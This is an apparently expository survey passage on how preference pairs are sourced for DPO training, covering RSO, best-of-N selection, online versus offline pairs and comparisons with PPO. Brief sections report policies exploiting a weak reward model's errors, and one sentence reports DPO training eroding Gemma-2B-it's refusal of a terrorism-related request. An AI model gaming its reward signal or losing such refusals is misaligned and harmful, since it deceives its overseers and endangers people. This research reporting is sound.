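Liu and colleagues used Google's T5 models, which are small and old by current standards. The main policy had 770 million parameters and the reward model had 11 billion. They tested the policies on Reddit summarization and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, both of which also appeared in the original DPO experiments. A larger language model, PaLM 2-L, compared each policy's responses with the reference texts used for SFT.

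The experiments compared three sources of pairs. Plain DPO used the human-labelled pairs directly. A second version took eight ordinary samples per prompt from the SFT model, and the reward model labelled them in pairs. The third was RSO. The table gives the win rates, including those from a later test with an 11-billion-parameter policy.

| Policy and task | DPO on human pairs | SFT samples, new labels | RSO |
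|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million, summaries | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| 770 million, dialogue | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| 11 billion, summaries | 85.0% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| 11 billion, dialogue | 52.8% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

In dialogue, nearly all the improvement came from labelling new samples, which raised the smaller policy's score by 15.6 points. Rejection sampling added only 1.4 more. On summaries, labelling new samples added 1.3 points and rejection sampling added 2.8. An unknown large model wrote the original dialogue pairs, while the summary pairs came from models more like the one in training, which is probably why new samples helped more in dialogue.

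The pairs in the second column differ from those in the first in more than their labels. The prompts for the new samples came from the SFT data, with four pairs per prompt, which allows about 468,000 pairs for summaries, compared with 93,000 labelled by people. The reward model was also 14 times larger than the main policy, so some of the gain may have come from training a smaller network on a larger one's preferences. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 11-billion-parameter policy was as large as the reward model and still gained 17.5 points in dialogue, though it gained only 1 point on summaries.

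Human raters disagreed with the AI judge on one of the comparisons. They saw one response from each of the three versions of the 770-million-parameter policy and chose the best.

| Task | DPO on human pairs | SFT samples, new labels | RSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 21% | 10% | 48% |
| Dialogue | 15% | 22% | 31% |

(The rest were ties.) RSO came first in both tasks. On summaries, raters chose the policy trained on ordinary SFT samples less often than plain DPO and gave it a lower average quality score, 3.74 against 3.84 out of 5. If the raters were right, labelling new samples made the summaries slightly worse, and the entire gain came from rejection sampling.

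Another comparison on summaries tests whether the acceptance rule matters. In a tournament, the reward model compares responses in pairs and the winners advance to the next round, so good responses appear in more of the training pairs. A tournament among all 64 SFT samples gave a win rate of 71.1%, against 71.9% for RSO. Pairing the same 64 samples only once gave 68.8%. Most of the benefit of rejection sampling therefore seems to come from concentrating on the higher-scoring responses out of many, which a tournament does without estimating π*. RSO is more efficient, since it used four pairs per prompt and the tournament used 63.

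Training on comparisons between good and worse responses also worked better than imitating the good ones. RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on its highest-scoring sample for each prompt, reached only 53.8% on summaries and 25.0% in dialogue. Its dialogue result was still slightly above that of plain DPO, which did poorly with the original dialogue pairs.

Liu and colleagues report that RSO's sampling and ranking took less than 10% of the total training time, because RSO does both once, before training, and can process all the prompts in parallel. They did not run PPO, so the experiments show that a reward model can improve the data for DPO but not whether the result matches reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

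### Good responses or large gaps

Sampling near π* makes both responses in a pair better and usually brings them closer together. Later studies tried to find out which of these changes matters.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which had a length-corrected win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on different pairs of them. With UltraFeedback prompts, when the worst response was always the rejected one, improving the preferred response from the second-worst to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always the preferred one, the quality of the rejected response made much less difference, and the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

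A follow-up test changed only the rejected responses, to vary the gap between them and the preferred ones. Widening the gap added 1.4 points in one dataset and 0.8 in another. Using better preferred responses with a similar gap added 7 to 9 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that the preferred responses matter most and in effect limit what DPO can learn.

They also show that if the preferred and rejected responses come from independent distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

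π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

With β = 1 and rejected responses from the reference policy, this is π_w, the distribution of the preferred responses. But DPO usually uses a much smaller β. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response that is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones becomes about 1,000 times as likely relative to the reference policy. The formula therefore allows DPO to move well beyond the distribution of the preferred responses, so it doesn't support a strict ceiling.

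Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, observed exactly this. Their simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1. Fine-tuning on the three-heading responses alone lowered the average to 4.4, and reversing the preferences in DPO lowered it to 1.1. The policy had learned the direction of the difference and continued far past both examples. (It ended up turning almost every word into a heading, which also shows the danger.)

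Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. The original Tülu 3 recipe samples responses from several models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and uses GPT-4o to choose between them. Geng and colleagues instead paired each response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred. The trained policy matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks, although neither Qwen model was stronger than the SFT model. They found that once the preferred responses were not much worse than the starting model's, the quality gap between the two responses in a pair mattered most.

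This seems to contradict the result of Pan and colleagues, who started from the same model. Part of the difference comes from what the two groups measured. The 10.7-point gain from better preferred responses was on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. On GSM8K, which tests mathematics, the same change in data raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.4%. The 11 benchmarks used by Geng and colleagues mostly test knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Training on weak pairs may be enough to improve these skills but not to produce the style of answer that wins chat comparisons.

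The two groups also meant different things by a gap. Geng and colleagues varied the difference in ability between the models that wrote the responses, while Pan and colleagues used a reward model to measure the difference in quality within each pair. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes these two gaps. Two pairs from the same two models can differ greatly in how much better the preferred response is.

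These findings complicate the case for RSO. Drawing from an estimate of π* should help by improving the preferred responses, but the rejected responses don't need to come from π* and may work better if they come from another source. In an experiment described in the next section, pairs from a strong policy did not help.

### Choosing the best and worst of many

Developers who have a reward model often use a simpler rule than RSO's. They sample several responses, then label the highest-scoring one preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected. More samples should give a better preferred response, which ought to help, given the evidence above.

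Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that this rule performs worse with enough samples. They trained two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on pairs drawn from 5 to 200 responses per prompt, and win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 fluctuated or fell as the number of responses grew. In another test with 400 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 42.0%, compared with a previously published 48.2% for the same rule with five samples.

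To find the cause, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. For each of the four models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results generally came from rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean rather than the worst one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean gave 48.2%, about 3 points more than pairing the best with the worst.

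The best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. A simpler explanation is that the worst of 200 responses is often obviously broken, so the policy learns little by rejecting it. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out that a pair barely affects training once the policy has learned to tell its two responses apart. If the implicit reward gap reaches 5, for example, the weight on the pair's gradient is only 0.007.

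Pairs whose responses were too similar gave much worse results. When the preferred response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was one standard deviation above it, the win rate was 34.6%. When the preferred response was the best of all and the rejected one was two standard deviations above the mean, the training loss stopped falling, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the policy struggling to tell the two apart. This is a risk for any method that draws both responses from near the top, including RSO with a small β.

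The fix is to choose the preferred response from all the samples but reject the worst of only five. With 400 samples, this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 49.1%. Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five as a proxy for two standard deviations below the mean, though for normally distributed scores it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below. The 49.1% score is less than a percentage point above the published figure for five samples, despite 80 times as much sampling.

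Kim, Bai and colleagues used a simple model to suggest when best-of-N selection is likely to help. In the model, responses are numbers and the policy is a normal distribution whose centre should move towards a target. Each pair contains the best of several samples and one ordinary sample. When the policy's centre is several standard deviations from the target, these pairs make the loss more sharply curved than pairs of ordinary samples do, which helps optimisation. At three standard deviations, their approximation gives about five times the curvature. Close to the target, the best samples bunch together and the curvature falls to at most three quarters of its value with ordinary pairs.

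Another experiment applied the approach to Tülu 3 8B, replacing the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the model's own highest-scoring samples. The resulting policy beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round, with new samples from the improved policy, the model won 52.1% of comparisons against the first-round policy and 58.6% against ordinary DPO. The gain from each round was small, and the second-round policy also had more training than the policies it was compared with.

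### Sampling towards π* without a reward model

A developer can sample directly from a DPO-trained policy, which is itself an estimate of π*, although RSO began from the claim that DPO cannot draw pairs from π* because it has no reward model. DPO lacks a reliable way to label the new responses, since its implicit reward is usually less accurate than an explicit reward model. People or an AI judge can provide those labels, and the implicit reward can still help select which responses they label.

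Shi, Zhou and Du designed a sampler that draws pairs from an estimated optimal policy. Half of the design is plain sampling. The other half pairs a response from a distribution tilted towards high implicit reward with a response from a distribution tilted towards low implicit reward, which makes large reward gaps more common. The logistic function is flat for large gaps, so errors in these pairs produce weak gradients, and sampling these pairs more often compensates.

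For a policy with a separate logit for each response and exact gradients, the error in every reward gap is provably at most 0.588^T after T steps of uniform sampling. With the tilted sampler, the bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002. Both samplers lead to the same policy, so the choice changes the speed of convergence but not the bias. The difference in speed is far smaller with noisy gradients, which are the only kind available in real training.

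In tests on language models, a practical version of the sampler gave a win rate against the starting model of 80.7% on a safety dataset, compared with 78.3% for ordinary sampling from the current policy. On a set of general prompts, the win rates were 84.4% and 83.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. The reward model that labelled the pairs also scored the results, so these figures don't show whether people would notice an improvement.

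Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derived a similar sampler from a different starting point. They show that when both responses come from the current policy, the gradient of the DPO loss generally differs in direction from that of the true RLHF objective. Their sampler sometimes draws both responses from the current policy, and otherwise draws one from a policy moved further from the reference policy and one from a policy moved closer to it. This aligns the two gradients, apart from a second-order error.

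The experiments tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, using a reward model in place of human labellers but not to select which responses to label. In iterative DPO, the method reached a similar reward to the usual sampling methods with over 40% less labelling and computation.

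## Experiments that compare fixed pairs with freshly sampled ones

Online training usually differs from offline training in more than the use of freshly sampled responses. An online run may also train on more responses, get its labels from a different judge or use a different loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, made the most careful early attempt to hold these other factors fixed. They also asked why an online policy should perform better when its reward model learns from the same preference pairs as an offline policy.

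### The same loss with old and new pairs

To set a known standard of preference, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on the original choices in each of four public datasets. They used each model to relabel every pair in its dataset and treated its outputs as correct from then on. Two datasets held Anthropic's dialogue pairs, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. The third held Reddit summaries, and the fourth held pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots.

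The policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters. The offline policy trained on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, Tang and colleagues first trained a proxy preference model of the same size on those pairs. The online policy then generated two responses to each prompt during training, and the proxy labelled one as preferred. If anything, this setup favours the offline policy, whose labels came directly from the gold preference model. Tang and colleagues also tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, though earlier work had tuned that setting on the summaries.

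Both policies used the loss from Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO:

L = (β [log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))] − 1/2)²

DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference between the two logarithms grows in favor of the preferred response, whereas IPO's loss is lowest when the difference is 1/(2β). With the baseline setting of β = 0.1, that is 5, so the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of about 148. At a difference of 10, the IPO loss is back at its starting value of 0.25, while the DPO loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.313. IPO therefore limits how far a one-sided label can move the policy.

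Tang and colleagues did not use PPO, because it needs samples from the current policy and has no natural offline version. They expect their results to carry over to DPO, since earlier work had found a similar trade-off between KL divergence and quality for DPO and the loss they used.

To score a policy, they had the gold model compare its responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained online against the gold model itself. They then plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the SFT model, so that the two methods could be compared at equal divergence. A comparison at equal computing time would have been less favourable to the online method. For both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. At the same divergence the online policy was generally better, and its best win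 rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two datasets.

### Five explanations for the gap

An online policy trains on responses from many versions of itself, so its data may simply cover a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy had the same responses and labels as the online one, but on every dataset except Chatbot Arena it did little better than ordinary offline training. With the pairs in their original order, the same procedure reproduced the online run almost perfectly. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance, but more shuffling lowered the win rate considerably.

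The coverage theorems do not predict this, because they concern which responses the data contain, not the order in which the policy trains on them. If training always found the exact minimum of the loss and the policy could represent it, the order would make no difference. The advantage of fresh pairs therefore seems to come partly from the path training takes. In an online run, the policy trains on each pair while it is still likely to generate similar responses.

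Another possible explanation is that offline pairs come from mediocre policies. Tang and colleagues tested this by generating both responses in each pair with the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labelling them with the gold model. Offline training on these much better responses barely improved on the SFT model.

They also examined whether the online policy wins because its judge is more accurate. The proxy preference model ranked about 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while the implicit reward of the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The proxy may have an advantage because it reads both responses together instead of scoring each one separately. But among the offline runs, how accurately a policy ranked pairs had almost no relation to its win rate. The online policies wrote better responses but ranked slightly fewer than half of the original pairs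 correctly.

So training a policy to rank responses more accurately is unlikely to make it generate better ones. The proxy's labels could still help. None of the policies, including the online ones, could rank their own samples reliably better than chance. The optimal policy would rank them perfectly if preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, so they were all probably far from optimal.

The fourth possible explanation was the loss, which trains on the contrast between two responses. Tang and colleagues replaced it with Best-of-2, which trains the policy to imitate only the winner of each pair. The online policy still did better on the summaries and one of the dialogue datasets, but this time training on the shuffled online pairs matched the online run quite well. Coverage can therefore explain the gap when a policy only imitates winners, though with a contrastive loss the timing of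 the pairs also matters.

Finally, Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on three of the tasks, keeping the proxy at 770 million. For each size, they compared the methods' best results, measured as the 90th percentile over all runs. Larger policies reached higher win rates at about the same KL divergence. On two of the tasks, training on shuffled online pairs came much closer to online training as the policy grew. Ordinary offline training caught up far more slowly, and they could not tell whether the gap would close or level off. They also expect that a larger proxy would improve the online runs and widen the gap again. The larger models trained for fewer steps with smaller batches, so this is weak evidence about scale, and 11 billion parameters is small compared with the models that companies deploy.

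Chatbot Arena was an exception throughout. Training on shuffled online pairs did almost as well as online training, and imitating the winners in the original dataset worked at least as well as imitating fresh ones. With larger policies, online and offline training gave similar results. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the winning response may be enough on this dataset. That would make sense if many of the answers came from chatbots much stronger than a small T5 model, since a weak policy can learn from answers it would never write itself.

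### Why preferred responses become less likely

Tang and colleagues also tracked the probability of the preferred responses in the original pairs. It fell in every run, and most in the offline runs. This can be harmless for an online policy, because the probability may move to better responses that it has sampled since. An offline policy samples no new responses during training, so its preferred responses lose probability to others that nobody has labelled. Its win rate can still improve, but much less directly than by imitating good responses and avoiding bad ones.

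The gradient shows when this happens. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l, so for a small step the log-probability of the preferred response changes in proportion to

g_w · (g_w − g_l) = |g_w|² − g_w · g_l

The change in the preferred response's log-probability is negative whenever the two gradients point in similar directions and g_l is large enough. Suppose |g_w| = 1, |g_l| = 2 and g_w · g_l = 1.2. The preferred response's log-probability then changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one's by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8. The difference between them grows by 2.6, so the loss falls even though both responses have become less likely. This is called gradient entanglement, one of several explanations that *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reviews.

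Responses that resemble each other tend to have similar gradients. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) discusses evidence linking the fall in probability to pairs whose responses have similar hidden representations, and gives a harmful example. Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but DPO training could make it comply by moving probability away from refusals. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses can work better against this than adding an imitation term to the loss.

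The squeezing effect is a different mechanism, which comes from the softmax function. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 14% and 1%, and a gradient step pushes down the last one. With a step size of 1 on the logits, the probabilities become about 69%, 20%, 10% and 0.2%. The second and third tokens also lose probability, and the most likely one gains everything the other three lose. If the same step pushes down the most likely token, the probabilities become about 45%, 36%, 18% and 1.1%, so all three alternatives gain.

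If each response were one token long, the push in favour of the preferred token would cancel this side effect. In longer responses, nothing cancels it after the two diverge, because the later tokens have different contexts.

Fresh pairs may work better partly because they consist mostly of responses that the current policy is likely to produce. Lowering the probability of such a response tends to make alternatives more likely. An old dataset contains many responses that the policy would rarely produce, and making those even less likely mainly raises the probability of responses that were already likely.

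Results from online training fit this account. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with online and semi-online DPO, the preferred responses did not lose much probability. Adding a term that rewards imitation of the preferred response, a common remedy in offline training, did not help.

Studies of offline training often report this fall. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses in a pair towards zero. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to an implicit reward that does not properly account for unseen responses, and adds a loss term that conserves the total probability of each pair. Such a term would counteract the drop from 0.06 to 0.025 in the first numerical example of DPO training.

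### Pairs from a strong policy and pairs from the starting model

Because pairs generated by the finished online policy had failed, Tang and colleagues tested other sources. They paired responses from the SFT model with responses from the online policy after 800 training steps, and responses from the 800-step policy with responses from the 4,000-step policy. They also had the original pairs, which resembled the SFT model's output because it had trained on both responses in each pair.

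The original pairs and pairs with one SFT response gave the best results, and the better of the two varied by dataset. Pairing responses from the 800-step policy with responses from the 4,000-step policy worked less well, even though these pairs combined good responses with a clear difference in quality. Pairs helped most when they included at least one response that the starting model might have written.

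This seems to contradict the argument for RSO, that preference pairs should come from the optimal policy. It also seems to contradict the theory of IPO, in which the best policy for a dataset should win often against the policy that generated that dataset, as far as the KL penalty allows. Tang and colleagues point out that the theory assumes a data distribution that gives every response some probability. A strong policy's samples cover only a small part of the possible responses.

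The formula from Pan and colleagues, in which DPO multiplies the reference policy by a power of π_w/π_l, shows how training can fail when a strong policy writes both responses. Suppose the SFT model often leaves answers incomplete and the strong policy never does. Complete answers are then equally common among the preferred and rejected responses, so the ratio does not favour them. The trained policy learns small refinements but still often leaves answers incomplete. With unlimited data and full coverage, a few incomplete answers would appear and be rejected, but a real dataset may contain none.

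RSO avoids most of this problem because it selects from the SFT model's own samples, and its best setting stayed fairly close to that model. The optimal policy can still be a good source for one response in each pair, as the calculation with mixed pairs in the previous section suggested. It becomes a good source for both once the policy in training is close to it. By the end of its run, Tang and colleagues' online policy was learning from pairs much like those from which the SFT model had learned almost nothing offline, but for the online policy these pairs were on-policy because it had generated the responses itself.

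Adding some fresh responses to an older dataset can improve results. Pan and colleagues mixed responses from their starting model into older UltraFeedback data. When these responses made up 10% of the data, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share gave 39.2%. The gain was only about 2 points when the preferred responses in the older data were poor. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose slightly, while scores on TruthfulQA mostly stayed level or fell.

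### How often to refresh the pairs

The shuffling test suggested that pairs can be slightly out of date without doing harm. Lanchantin and colleagues measured how out of date they can be for DPO itself, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varying s, the number of training steps between updates to the generating model. Their offline pairs also came from the starting model, and the same reward model or answer checker labelled them, so offline DPO differed mainly in that its generating model was never updated.

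The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the score on Arena-Hard. The mathematics and chat results come from separately trained models.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported | not reported |
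| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | not reported | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On all four benchmarks, offline DPO improved results about half as much as online DPO. In mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step, and GRPO did about as well as either. Less frequent updates are useful in practice because the generator can produce many responses in parallel while training continues.

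The chat runs needed fresher pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues found s = 100 too unstable with their settings, and on Arena-Hard even s = 10 lost much of the advantage over offline DPO. The runs used only 1,000 prompts, so one pass took 32 steps. An interval of 100 steps would have meant training for about three passes on responses from the same outdated model.

Reinforcement learning systems that generate responses and train at the same time also tolerate short delays. *DORA* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality with responses up to three updates old, while *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that allowing longer delays slows early training. Kim and colleagues' theory, in which each batch improves the next, also supports regular updates over updates at every step.

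Fresh responses may explain only part of the difference between offline and online DPO, because Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference policy along with the generator in some runs. A newer reference lets the policy move further from where it started than the fixed reference in offline DPO allows. In the mathematics runs, keeping the reference fixed made responses more likely to collapse to very short ones, with worse results.

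The chat scores also call for some caution. Responses grew longer during online training because the reward model favoured length, so Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing their final checkpoints. The gains did not extend to other abilities. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics prompts together, with an answer checker for the mathematics, raised accuracy to 57.3% and still improved the chat scores.

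Online DPO has done better in image generation too. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compares online and offline DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using five measures of quality. On all five, online DPO's win rate against the original model was higher than offline DPO's, by between 3 and 19 points. The preferred images in the offline dataset were generally better than those the model produced during training, so better training images do not explain online DPO's advantage.

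### An experiment that favoured fixed pairs

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, found the opposite when studying preference training in languages other than English. For each prompt, the policy wrote 64 responses, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored them. The method pairs the best response with the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the mean, a rule based on work by Xiao and colleagues, and then trains with ordinary offline DPO.

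One model, EuroLLM-9B, was also trained with online DPO, using the same reward model and 16 responses per prompt. On seven sets of Danish language tasks, offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain. The average score under online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model's and varied more.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott blame a feedback loop. An online policy trains on a reward model's scores for its own changing responses, so it can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. In offline training, the reward model scores the responses once, before the policy can adapt to it. Zhang and colleagues add that their result matches a proof by Pan and colleagues that online DPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

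Pan and colleagues' proof does not apply to CroCo's online runs, where the current policy wrote both responses and the preferred ones could therefore improve during training. The proof covers a special case in which the preferred responses are fixed in advance and only the rejected ones come from the current policy. For small β, the gradient is then close to that of imitating the preferred responses with an added KL penalty. Their experiment supports this, since the two methods reached win rates of 37.6% and 35.8% on AlpacaEval after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model's win rate was only 12.7%, so online DPO helped considerably even in this special case.

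The feedback loop is a danger. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the proxy's accuracy declined as the online policy moved away from the data the proxy had trained on. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters with several judges and checked the results on seven standard benchmarks. With a small, weak judge, win rates as scored by that judge often passed 90% while average benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Some of these failures were erratic. Gemma-2B lost 12 points on average with the weak judge, but the standard deviation between runs was 14, so some runs collapsed and others did not.

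Oh and colleagues also used Skywork-Reward-V2, the same reward model as in CroCo. The damage was then much milder, and in one set of tests win rates stayed around 50% to 60%. They did not run offline DPO for comparison, so their study cannot show that fixed pairs would have been safer. (Their main question was whether it pays to select the most informative pairs for labelling. Random pairs from the current policy worked about as well, and selection took about 20 times as long.)

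Exploitation also doesn't usually leave a score near its starting value. If the policy had learned to exploit the reward model, its reward should have risen while its other abilities got worse, as in the runs with the weak judge. A flat score could equally mean that the policy hardly changed. Comparing its reward with its benchmark score over time would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison covers only the benchmark score.

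The result may have simpler explanations. If reward scores are normally distributed, the best of 64 responses is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 only about 1.8. Offline DPO therefore probably had better preferred responses. Its pairs also had little time to become stale, because they came from the starting model and one pass over 20,000 prompts takes only about 310 steps. The reward model was trained only on English preference data, which could have made it less reliable in Danish, though it did well on a multilingual test of reward models.

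The half-point difference comes from one model and one language, and Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call it suggestive. It does show that online DPO isn't certain to help, particularly when offline pairs are already on-policy and carefully chosen. But an external reward model can't by itself explain CroCo's result, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used one, and online DPO won by a wide margin in their chat runs.

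Zhang, Basirat and Elliott separately tested whether the policy has to generate its own pairs. They trained EuroLLM-9B on responses from a different model with 3 billion parameters. When they trained on all the languages together, these responses gave worse results than EuroLLM's own in five of seven languages. They conclude that the source of the responses matters more than their quality, but the other model was also smaller, so the test changed both source and quality. In Danish, the language of the online comparison, the other model's responses worked better, with a gain of 1.7 points against 1.1.

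### When a model's own responses are too weak

At the start of training, other models' responses can work better than the policy's own. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice…?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for one or two rounds. Each round used pairs either from UltraFeedback, which contains responses written by other models, or from the policy itself. The same preference model labelled both kinds. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

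| Source of the pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B, SFT version | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback again | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback, then own responses | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama 3 always gained more from its own responses, and reached 44.5% after two rounds of training on them. Zephyr gained more from UltraFeedback at first, but after that round it gained almost 10 points more from its own responses. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, hardly improved with any training, and starting with its own responses made it slightly worse.

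Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A policy first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer, then high-quality responses to refine what it has learned. By the second stage, its own responses are often the best available. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that a weak policy rarely writes good answers, so the judge usually has to choose between poor ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had gone through preference training before the experiment began, while Zephyr's SFT version had not. The Chatbot Arena result in Tang and colleagues' study may have the same cause.

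More recently, Zhang, Zhou and Cai questioned whether fresh responses are the main benefit of online training. In controlled experiments, they identified the explicit preference model as a key reason iterative DPO beats offline DPO. They then built DP3O, an offline method that trains a preference model and distils it into the policy. It performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

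This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments. A preference model labelled both Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs and Lanchantin and colleagues' offline chat pairs, but neither set closed the gap. One possible difference is that the judge in those experiments only named a winner, whereas DP3O (Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization) trains the policy on each response's probability of winning. A policy that learns from probabilities can tell a narrow win from a clear one, even if the pairs are old.

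## Benchmark comparisons of DPO with reinforcement learning

Most experiments in the previous section kept the loss fixed and changed the source of the pairs. But developers often choose between offline DPO and a complete reinforcement learning system, which differ in many ways. The first comparison of the two favoured DPO.

### The 2023 results and their PPO baseline

Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and PPO to train GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. As sampling became more random, PPO's win rate fell towards that of the untrained model, while DPO's fell much less. When the same models summarised news articles, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%, although the PPO model had also trained on extra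 Reddit prompts without labels.

In direct comparisons of the two models' Reddit summaries, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about 6 points for 272 responses. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness, but only 47% when it did not. DPO's lead was therefore small enough for the wording of the judge's prompt to reverse it.

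How much we can learn about PPO from these results depends on how well it was working. In the film review task, Rafailov and colleagues normalised the rewards, used 1,024 samples per step and tuned other settings. DPO still earned more reward at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. But the DPO loss is derived from the policies that earn the most reward possible for a given KL divergence, and PPO with the true reward aims for those same policies. Since this version of PPO had no learned reward model whose errors could hold it back, it must have fallen short because it optimised poorly.

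Rafailov et al. describe tuning PPO only for the film-review task. For dialogue, they took a publicly available PPO model and could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. They used best-of-128 selection as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well. The 2023 results are good evidence that DPO works with almost no tuning, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned PPO.

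### What tuning does for PPO

Xu and colleagues, whose three-response counterexample appeared earlier, tuned PPO much more thoroughly. They found that three changes mattered: rescaling the advantages within each batch, using larger batches, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the policy being trained, so that the KL penalty does not tie the trained policy to the SFT model for the whole run.

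The table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time. The dialogue scores come from a separate reward model that evaluated Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's data. The other columns show the share of APPS programming problems that Code Llama 34B solved with at least one of five programs.

| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
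| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches too | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference too | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On introductory APPS problems, basic PPO scored half as high as the SFT model, while iterative DPO reached 34.2%. A comparison using only basic PPO would therefore have clearly favored DPO. In dialogue, tuning PPO made little difference, and even basic PPO scored higher than offline DPO (0.611) and iterative DPO (0.678).

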